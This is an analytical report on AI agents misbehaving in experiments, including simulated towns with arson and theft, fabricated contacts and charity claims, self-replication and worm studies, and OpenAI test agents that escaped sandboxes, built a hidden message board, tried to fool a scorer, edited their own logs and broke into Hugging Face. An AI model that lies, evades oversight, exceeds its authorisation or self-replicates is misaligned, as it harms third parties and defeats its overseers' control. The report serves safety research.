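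Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these failures can happen, not how often they do, and they did not record every failed attack. Their study is good evidence that people can talk such agents into serious mistakes, but weak evidence about what agents do when left with a goal for weeks, because these agents mostly waited.

### Arson in the simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that sells AI to businesses, built agents and put ten in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could move around, talk, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

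Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports 683 crimes in the town run by Gemini 3 Flash. The Grok 4.1 Fast town reached 183 in about four days, by which time all its agents were dead. GPT-5-mini's agents committed two crimes, but neglected to do what they needed to survive and died within a week. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agents committed none and all survived. The mixed town had 352 crimes according to the company's report, but 237 according to its paper.

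The scenario arguably invited this behavior. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions, which told each agent "YOU WILL DIE" if its energy ran out. Agents also had to maintain their "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, though they added that physical violence was criminal. The instructions also explained how to steal the credits agents needed to buy energy, while calling theft illegal and risky. One role required an agent to "manufacture productive conflict", and another to "take what you can". Agents were even given a tool for burning down buildings. A person who read all this could reasonably take it for the rules of a game in which players are allowed to commit crimes.

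The objection explains why crime was an option, but every town had the same instructions, and Claude's agents went 15 days without committing any. GPT-5-mini's low count is less impressive because its agents did so little of anything. Roles don't explain the pattern either. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, two committed 114 and 102 crimes, while the one whose role was to manufacture conflict committed three. The design and the model both seem to matter, and chance may matter a good deal as well. The company varied only the models. To find out how much the design contributed, it would have to rerun the towns without, for example, the reward for punching people.

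Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and found broadly consistent results, but its published figures come from one run of each. It also used cheaper models, including a version of Grok that does not reason before acting. The company says it makes no causal claims about the models, and Akkil and colleagues say they are not ranking them. Fortune's report nevertheless has a ranking in its headline, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026).

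Some of the company's interpretations go too far. It writes that, under their neighbours' influence, Claude agents in the mixed town "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". Akkil and colleagues count three crimes in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. One agent, whose role was to take risks that others avoided, committed all three. An increase from zero to three in a single run is very thin evidence that the neighbours were a bad influence.

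Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation does not fit the Grok town, which ended within four days.

The towns had no overall goal, but each role came with a long-term aim, and some agents stuck to theirs. A Claude agent called Lovely, whose job was to preserve the town's history, was still doing so on the twelfth day, when it published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. The analysis cited earlier papers by agents in the town and made four predictions to check later. Lovely also built a monument to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues describe the research as self-organised. Lovely's role description included something close to the monument, but less obviously the statistics.

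### Invented facts and the influence of other agents

In all three experiments, agents acted on false information. While planning the park event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents treated it as real. AI Village estimates that this wasted more than eight hours. The model also invented a budget and a phone. It would fill a gap with made-up placeholder data and later treat that data as real.

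In the mixed town, the agents voted to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for the arrival and wrote a letter of welcome. They pursued this goal quite competently, but it was based on a false record.

Some false claims could also benefit the agents that made them. In the crime-free Claude town, agents that still had credits told others that they had run out and would shut down without help. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases against the town's accounts, more than in any other town. In the Village, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, and most contained fabrications, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist. The Village's staff searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent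 wrote that it would make something up and then did so. Many other false claims came with no such statement, so the written reasoning does not show whether they were lies or mistakes.

Working in a group did not reliably help the agents. When the Village's staff gave some of its goals to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole group. Sharing information spread o3's imaginary contacts, but it also let weaker players in a video game contest copy the games that others were winning. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent's warning made another more cautious, but Ash passed its compromised constitution to a third agent without being asked. How much other agents help seems to depend on whether anyone in the group checks the information they share, which agents in these experiments often didn't do.

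### Real consequences, and how long a failure stays true

The simulated crimes hurt nobody, although OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes them as "real realized harm". The harm in *Agents of Chaos* was real but small, and fell mostly on people connected with the study. An owner had to reinstall his agent's email, and Ash's email contacts, including members of the lab, received an alarming message that accused an invented person of a serious threat. The Village's failures were the least dramatic of the three, but its agents dealt with strangers who had not agreed to take part. Some received false claims about charities, and others got thank-you emails that they regarded as spam.

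Whether these failures are evidence about current agents depends on their causes. Gemini misclicked for two weeks because it was bad at operating a screen, and an agent with a direct connection to the shop's software might have avoided the problem. By the end of 2025, the staff had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon its goals or invent resources as o3 had, and Gemini 3 Pro carried on through setbacks that would have stopped its predecessor. The staff observed only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated memories, so their observations don't measure the improvement precisely. The plea for help came from an early-2025 model and doesn't prove that agents in general cannot pursue long goals.

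Problems with memory have lasted longer, as Gemini 3.1's forbidden threads show. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some of the failures they found, but think one may be fundamental: a language model cannot reliably tell whether to follow its owner's instructions or a stranger's message, because it receives both as the same kind of text.

Greater ability can also make a failure worse. The Village's agents sent their 300 promotional emails in the last months of 2025, when they were already staying on task better and were generally more truthful. Only a few dozen arrived, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. A more capable agent with the same habit of exaggerating would have looked up the right addresses, and more of the emails would have arrived.

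## Capability: copying from machine to machine in test networks

Agents that spend weeks tidying spreadsheets can still be good at well-defined technical jobs. One is self-replication, in which an agent installs a working copy of its model and harness on another machine. To test this, researchers order an agent to break into a computer on a closed network and copy itself there, then check whether the copy works. Two studies from May and June 2026 found that agents could do this, and that the copies could make further copies. Because the researchers gave the order, neither study shows whether an agent would copy itself unasked.

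### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

One verified success shows that an agent can do something, but only under conditions like those of the test, including the prompt, harness, time limit and difficulty of the target. An agent that has broken into an unprotected server may be unable to break into a protected one.

A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, because even an agent that really tried might have succeeded with a clearer prompt, better tools or another attempt. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside harnesses in late 2024 raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% over a minimal harness. AISI also warns that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

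If the agent still fails after testers try several harnesses and prompts, allow plenty of time, and confirm from the transcripts that it was trying, they can reasonably conclude that the ability is missing or very hard to bring out. But they have to test again when a better model or harness appears.

Early replication tests gave nearly opposite results. In 2024, OpenAI and Google reported that their models could complete few of the steps in self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) then reported tests of agents built on two weaker models, using a harness with more planning steps. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told each agent to replicate itself on the machine it was already running on. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The companies had used different tasks, so the harness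 may not explain all of the difference. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 32 systems copied themselves to a device they could already access. RepliBench, AISI's set of replication tasks, covers more of the obstacles, such as identity checks and paying for computing power, but tests them separately. On 11 of its tasks, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. None of these tests required an agent to break into a machine and then copy itself there.

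### Breaking in and copying on a single instruction

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In their basic set-up, an agent ran on one simulated machine. An isolated network connected that machine to a second, which ran a web application with a security weakness.

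In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent to take full control of a named target, extract its login details and get a copy of the model and harness running there. They also told it that it had full permissions and must not stop early. The researchers therefore chose the goal and the target but left most of the means to the agent. They wrote 22 versions of the prompt, some of which presented the job as a capture-the-flag exercise, an authorised penetration test or a safety evaluation.

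Air and colleagues built four web applications and planted one common type of weakness in each. The agent's prompt didn't specify which type to look for. Each application also held the login details for its own machine, so an agent that got into the application could easily take over the machine. They acknowledge that real applications rarely expose login details this way.

Each run had eight milestones. The first four were steps in the break-in: finding the application, getting the login details, logging in and confirming full control. The other four were steps in the copying: finding the model's files, transferring them, starting the copy and getting a response from it. A run counted as a success only if the copy responded.

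The table gives the results for the first target. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without a refusal, of all runs | Took full control | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 100% | 6% |
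| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 of 50 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 of 127 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 94% | 33% |

The only models that copied themselves were three versions of Qwen. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, and an agent using them can't access their weights, so in those runs it installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude's 81% result is good evidence that it can break into a simple server and install a large model there, but not that it can copy itself.

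For most of these models, copying was harder than breaking in. GPT-5 took full control of the target in 45 of 47 runs and transferred the weights in 20, but never got the model started. Better tools might change that. Zero successes in 47 runs also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If GPT-5's true rate were 5%, it would still have about a 9% chance of failing all 47 runs (0.95^47).

Newer models did much better on the same task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 29 of 36.

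Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but with refusals counted, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 12 of 82 runs (15%). Refusals can also depend on trivial details. In a later series, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs, which the researchers attribute to the target's name appearing in the prompt.

Air and colleagues stress that Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33%. The comparison isn't fair, because the two models were tested under different conditions. The Qwen runs split the job between two agents so that neither would fill its context window, and they copied a model with 27 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 worked alone and had to install a model with 122 billion parameters, about 119 gigabytes of files. GPT-5.4 also had only 36 runs, so its true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and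 50%.

### Copies that make copies

To keep spreading, a copy must be able to break into the next machine. Air and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they saved the machine on which an agent had installed a working copy, restarted it and pointed the copy at a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B produced another working copy in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. The copies still nearly always found the next application. But the researchers' software launched each step from copies that had already worked, so these runs don't show that copies can keep spreading on their own.

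The second test does show a chain of copies. The researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its model and harness there, and gave the copy the original prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. They had arranged for the same name to lead to the next target each time, so the agents didn't have to search for targets.

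This one chain proves that such copying can happen, but not that it usually does. The researchers give no success rate for the chain. If the 33% success rate from the first target applied at every step, about 4% of attempts would complete all three steps (0.33^3).

In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Nothing in the prompt had suggested this, so it is a small example of an agent choosing its own method. Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often.

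### A worm whose model fits on one graphics processor

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop it by patching the flaws it relied on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a worm built from AI agents could work out a separate attack for each machine it encountered.

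The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to imitate a company's network, with Linux and Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none ran antivirus or active firewall software, so the results may not carry over to defended networks. The researchers released one agent into the network, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

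In an average run, the agents correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied themselves to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives 73.8% for full control, which appears to be a share of the weaknesses identified. The copies reached up to seven generations. Because an agent could edit its own code, and with it the logs, the researchers also inspected each machine from outside to confirm that it had been taken over.

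Individual agents were much less reliable than these totals suggest. They identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. Most failures came from mistakes in the attack code, such as mismatched quotation marks, after the agent had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable approach. Once the agents had full control of a machine, they got a copy running on it 88% of the time.

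The 88% figure depended a good deal on the harness. At first, agents often made mistakes when installing the software a copy needed, so the researchers wrote tools to handle the installation, and the agent had to step in only when those tools failed. The harness also kept a record of what agents had discovered and supplied technical facts that a small model might not know. Three machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. With published information about those weaknesses, agents took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

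Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations underrated small models because their harnesses were too simple. This is plausible and fits what happened to the early negative results on replication. Running the same model on the same network with a simple harness would be the cleanest test.

Copying also involved less in the main experiment than it did in Palisade's. The researchers didn't have enough graphics processors to equip all 15 networks realistically, so every agent sent its requests to a shared pool of them outside the virtual machines. An agent that copied itself therefore installed its harness but not its model. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents the login details for five machines with graphics processors, and the agents installed and ran everything, including the model, in 22 of 32 attempts. The paper's description of a worm that runs on stolen computing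 power is a fair inference from the two tests together, but the 15 main runs didn't show a worm doing so for a week.

The researchers had placed the barriers around the network outside the virtual machines, where the agents couldn't change them, and those barriers held. But agents sometimes edited the harness's list of addresses they were not to attack, removing a machine they were about to target. Some also removed a safety check that was stopping new copies from starting.

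### Why unreliable agents still spread

An agent that fails more than half the time could still work as a worm, because another copy can try the same machine later. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1-*p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one success is 1-(1-*p*)^*n*.

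With *p* at 44%, the chance of at least one success is:

- 44% after one attempt
- 69% after two attempts
- 82% after three attempts
- 94% after five attempts

Even a very unreliable agent gets there eventually. At 5% per attempt, the chance is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty.

In Guan and colleagues' tests, nine of the 44 attempts on one Linux server succeeded. The worm still took the server in nine of the 15 runs, because the agents tried about three times per run.

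Retrying also affects whether a worm grows or dies out. A worm grows only if each copy produces more than one further copy on average. At the 6% success rate that Air and colleagues measured at the third step, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one more. A copy with one target and one attempt will probably produce none, but a copy with dozens of similar targets within reach may produce several.

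### When attempts are not independent

The formula can badly overstate the danger if some targets are much harder than others. If agents succeed 88% of the time against half the machines in a network and never against the other half, their average success rate is 44%, and the formula gives a 94% chance of taking any given machine within five attempts. In fact, the agents would take almost all of the easy half and none of the rest, so they would stall at about half the network.

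Guan and colleagues' network was a milder version of this. Agents took over one machine in all 15 attempts, but took over two others only once each, in 49 and 54 attempts. The spread slowed as the difficult machines became a larger share of those remaining. Because agents spent so many attempts on them, the paper's counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The paper reports an overall rate of 44%, so even the choice of *p* depends on how one counts.

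Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, since they run the same model in the same harness. In this experiment, agents often made up web addresses and wasted effort on them. If one copy fails against a website for that reason, the next is fairly likely to fail too. An earlier attempt can also damage the target, so that an attack that would have worked no longer does.

Dependence can also help the worm. Several machines in the network could be entered only with passwords stored on other machines. An agent was unlikely to get into these machines until some copy found the right password and shared it. Success then became much more likely.

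In one run, the researchers mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly through the test network. After 80 hours, the researchers shut the agents down but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network a second time. The researchers left this run out of their main results. Its attempts can't be treated as independent, because one discovery changed the odds of success for nearly all of them.

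### Smaller models and cheaper devices

Both studies needed at least one powerful graphics processor to run the model, which most computers don't have. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at whether cheap household devices could run a model instead. The two Anthropic researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the boxes cost $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a thousand-token reply takes about 43 minutes. The study shows that such hardware can run a model, but because the researchers set up the boxes themselves, it doesn't show that an agent can take over such hardware.

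In a separate test of installation, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In a simplified test of the whole process, an agent using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters to eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻. Notes that one generation left for the next raised the success rate for installation from 45% to as much as 84%, so these attempts weren't independent either.

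Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a more basic objection, that the experiments don't show self-replication because the model in control ran elsewhere. The critics are right that "self-replication" is the wrong word, since GLM-5.2 installed a different and much smaller model, much as Claude installed Qwen in Palisade's test. The results are still evidence that an agent can do the work that self-replication requires, at least in a simplified setting.

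Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They expected such models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. Five months before Zhou and Freeman's study, Air and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had produced a chain of three complete copies. The findings are compatible because their agent moved between rented servers that all had powerful graphics processors, and its prompt laid out the main steps.

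## Acting outside the task: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, although nobody had ordered them to. Their task was to solve security puzzles in closed sandboxes. In the replication studies, by contrast, researchers ordered agents to break into machines that existed only for the experiment.

Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from two investigations published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI described its own investigation in a technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices for the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and Redwood Research both study risks from AI.

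### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Each task names a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a flag. Under the instructions, any other route counts as a failure. But not every flaw can be exploited this way, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution of the intended kind. One agent, for example, had to retrieve its flag through a bug whose output the program discarded.

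OpenAI found 198 of the tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly. This share is lower than the authors' estimate, perhaps because OpenAI accepted any correct flag, however the model had obtained it.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous security work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But all the sandboxes could reach one shared service, the package repository Artifactory, so that agents could install software.

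About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and the longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to get involved in what followed.

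### Warning signs from April onward

The behaviour had begun during training. According to OpenAI, an agent first left an unexpected file in Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It tried to reach them through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and started writing their own.

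People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the break-in:

- By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through Artifactory. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
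- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken it over.

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, which also erased the messages, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. It writes that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Responders had come across the board eight days earlier, but the information seems not to have reached those leaders.

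OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have". The stronger wording is fairer because the June alert involved the same test, the same service and much the same behaviour.

Erasing the board also did not change the model, which had been in training while the first board was in use. OpenAI later found in its training records that agents had sometimes earned rewards by going outside their tasks. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way into where the original was stored and copied it. It got a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them. The rate of unauthorised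 communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

### The message board returns

Late on 8 July, the agent whose bug produced no usable output, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that many other agents were using the same copy of Artifactory and that it could leave text where they would see it, so it posted a request for ideas.

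A smaller message board had appeared several hours earlier, but this one quickly replaced it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most agents in the test never used the board. OpenAI withheld exactly how many agents there were, but if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used it. Those that did were mostly stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved.

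Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents organised themselves. They set up personal mailboxes and posted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. To replace a shared file whose owner had gone quiet, one agent looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

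The agents were far from perfectly organised. One with a riskier plan gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it, and none did. Another complained that a fellow agent had ignored requests to pause its programs, which were blocking a shared queue. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure how much the coordination helped the agents towards their goals and how much it distracted them, although some of the agents' experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone.

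### A check that OpenAI never ran

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the others could work out their flags without attacking anything. Another agent later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. The board now contained a method for calculating the correct flag for any task, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

The agents thought this would fail because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. But OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. The agents' mistake was reasonable, because they had also read in their instructions that other routes would count as failures.

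From then on, much of the work on the board went into deceiving a scorer that didn't exist. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and disqualify them. A newcomer, shown as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, had the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and PHASEONE[big] then organised hundreds of agents to find ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board.

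The agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions and looked for ways to interfere with the scoring. Some agents also altered records of their own actions. By the end of 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned incorrectly about how they would be graded. Many kept working on the Hugging Face attack days after they had the correct flag, which did not improve their scores.

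### The break-in

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same search. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on the site. The dataset held records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login.

By then, agents had got back onto the internet through a newly discovered weakness in Artifactory. They had also taken over a customer's sandbox on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used that sandbox as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not affected.

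On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public web, 14 by OpenAI's count, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal files, including credentials for production systems. After a second agent reproduced this, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join the attack. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

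In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Between 11 and 13 July, they:

- ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for the live site;
- gained full control of at least one server;
- downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data;
- collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system.

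About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that were active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. These agents had already joined a forbidden message board, and most had been looking for ways to cheat, so we can't conclude from this that 90% of OpenAI's agents would attack a company if they had the chance.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know which one. The remaining agents continued until 13 July, when Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion on its own, shut them out. One agent took the resulting error as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

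The agents chose Hugging Face as a target, chose their methods, and corrected most of their own mistakes. This makes the break-in far more autonomous than the espionage campaign of 2025, in which people picked the targets and approved each escalation. But the agents' goal came from the tasks OpenAI had given them. Many of the agents could not complete those tasks, and OpenAI had given them the time and computing power to keep trying.

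### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data.

Agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July, they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of connected servers, and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in there. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the following day, eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended.

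OpenAI already had software that checked models' chains of thought for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym tasks with the harness and prompt that its customers use. In these preliminary tests, agents compromised other systems at less than a hundredth of the earlier rate. The difference suggests that the break-in depended on the stripped-down test setting as well as the model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt.

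### What the agents gave as their reasons

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the agents' reasoning and record each motive it found, and most agents had more than one.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
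| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When Sol had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or other agents' records to about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these motives often overlap, because an agent might read records of earlier attempts to learn how those attempts were scored. They also did not have time to check Sol's labels carefully.

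Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. JAN183411, one of the attack's main coordinators, wrote that even if all the earlier attempts had failed, the "logs could have novel exploration". PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also supply the programs in the test, and assigned agents to look for a connection. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] seems to have dropped the idea.

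The agents recognized that the attack was not part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was allowed. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, but many agents said plainly that they were out of scope, and the instructions left little room to interpret the attack as permitted.

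Other agents could also prompt a hesitant agent to proceed. OpenAI describes one that set out to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although the second had no authority to approve an attack on Hugging Face.

A few agents refused. One saw that others were taking over Hugging Face's machines, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risks. But Wijk and colleagues found that, in general, agents expressed ethical doubts and then carried on.

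### Sacrifices, a veto and no call for help

Some agents volunteered for experiments that might crash their own machines or make their tasks impossible to finish, so that others could learn from the result. In one case, an agent encouraged another to try something that might cause a crash it couldn't recover from. The second agent announced the experiment and never reported back. Others on the board soon warned everybody not to repeat it.

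Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed that they were "poisoned" and could no longer pass. This makes their sacrifices look less generous. Recruiters used these beliefs and low budgets to persuade them. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It was wrong, because a poisoned agent could still have submitted its flag and passed.

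Low stakes don't explain why so many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, but training may. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to settings without the tool. People disagree about what this behaviour shows about an agent's intent.

One exchange shows how uneven the agents' limits were. During the attack, an agent realised that the sandbox on Modal gave it access to email credentials. It considered emailing a researcher from the hijacked account to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means getting access by manipulating people, and the first agent dropped it. Yet 38148c had posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials and found the first way into the company's servers.

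No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues had Sol search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One wrote that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." No person was in the conversation, and OpenAI had given the agents no obvious way to raise an alarm. But although agents spent days finding hidden routes onto the internet, they did not look for a way to contact a person. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, where the other agents were working on the attack.

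### Were the agents after the answers?

The first public account, which OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, was simpler. OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". News reports repeated this account. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, described models that hacked a company "to steal the answers to a benchmark".

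Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. This fits the order of events better. The board could produce correct flags on 9 July, two days before the break-in, so agents had no need to steal them. They might still have wanted a worked example of an attack that used the intended flaw. But many were already confident that their tasks had no such solution, and if they were right, there was no example to steal.

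The first account was more incomplete than false. Solutions or records of other attempts came up in the reasoning of 89 of the 100 agents, and about 30 seem to have been attracted mainly by these. In its August report, OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, although it says in a summary from the same day that most of them already had the correct flag.

The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away the answers would not have stopped these agents. An agent looking for the answer to one task would gain little by helping agents with other tasks. But a way to fool the scorer would have worked for all of them, which helps to explain why hundreds of agents with different tasks joined the same attack.

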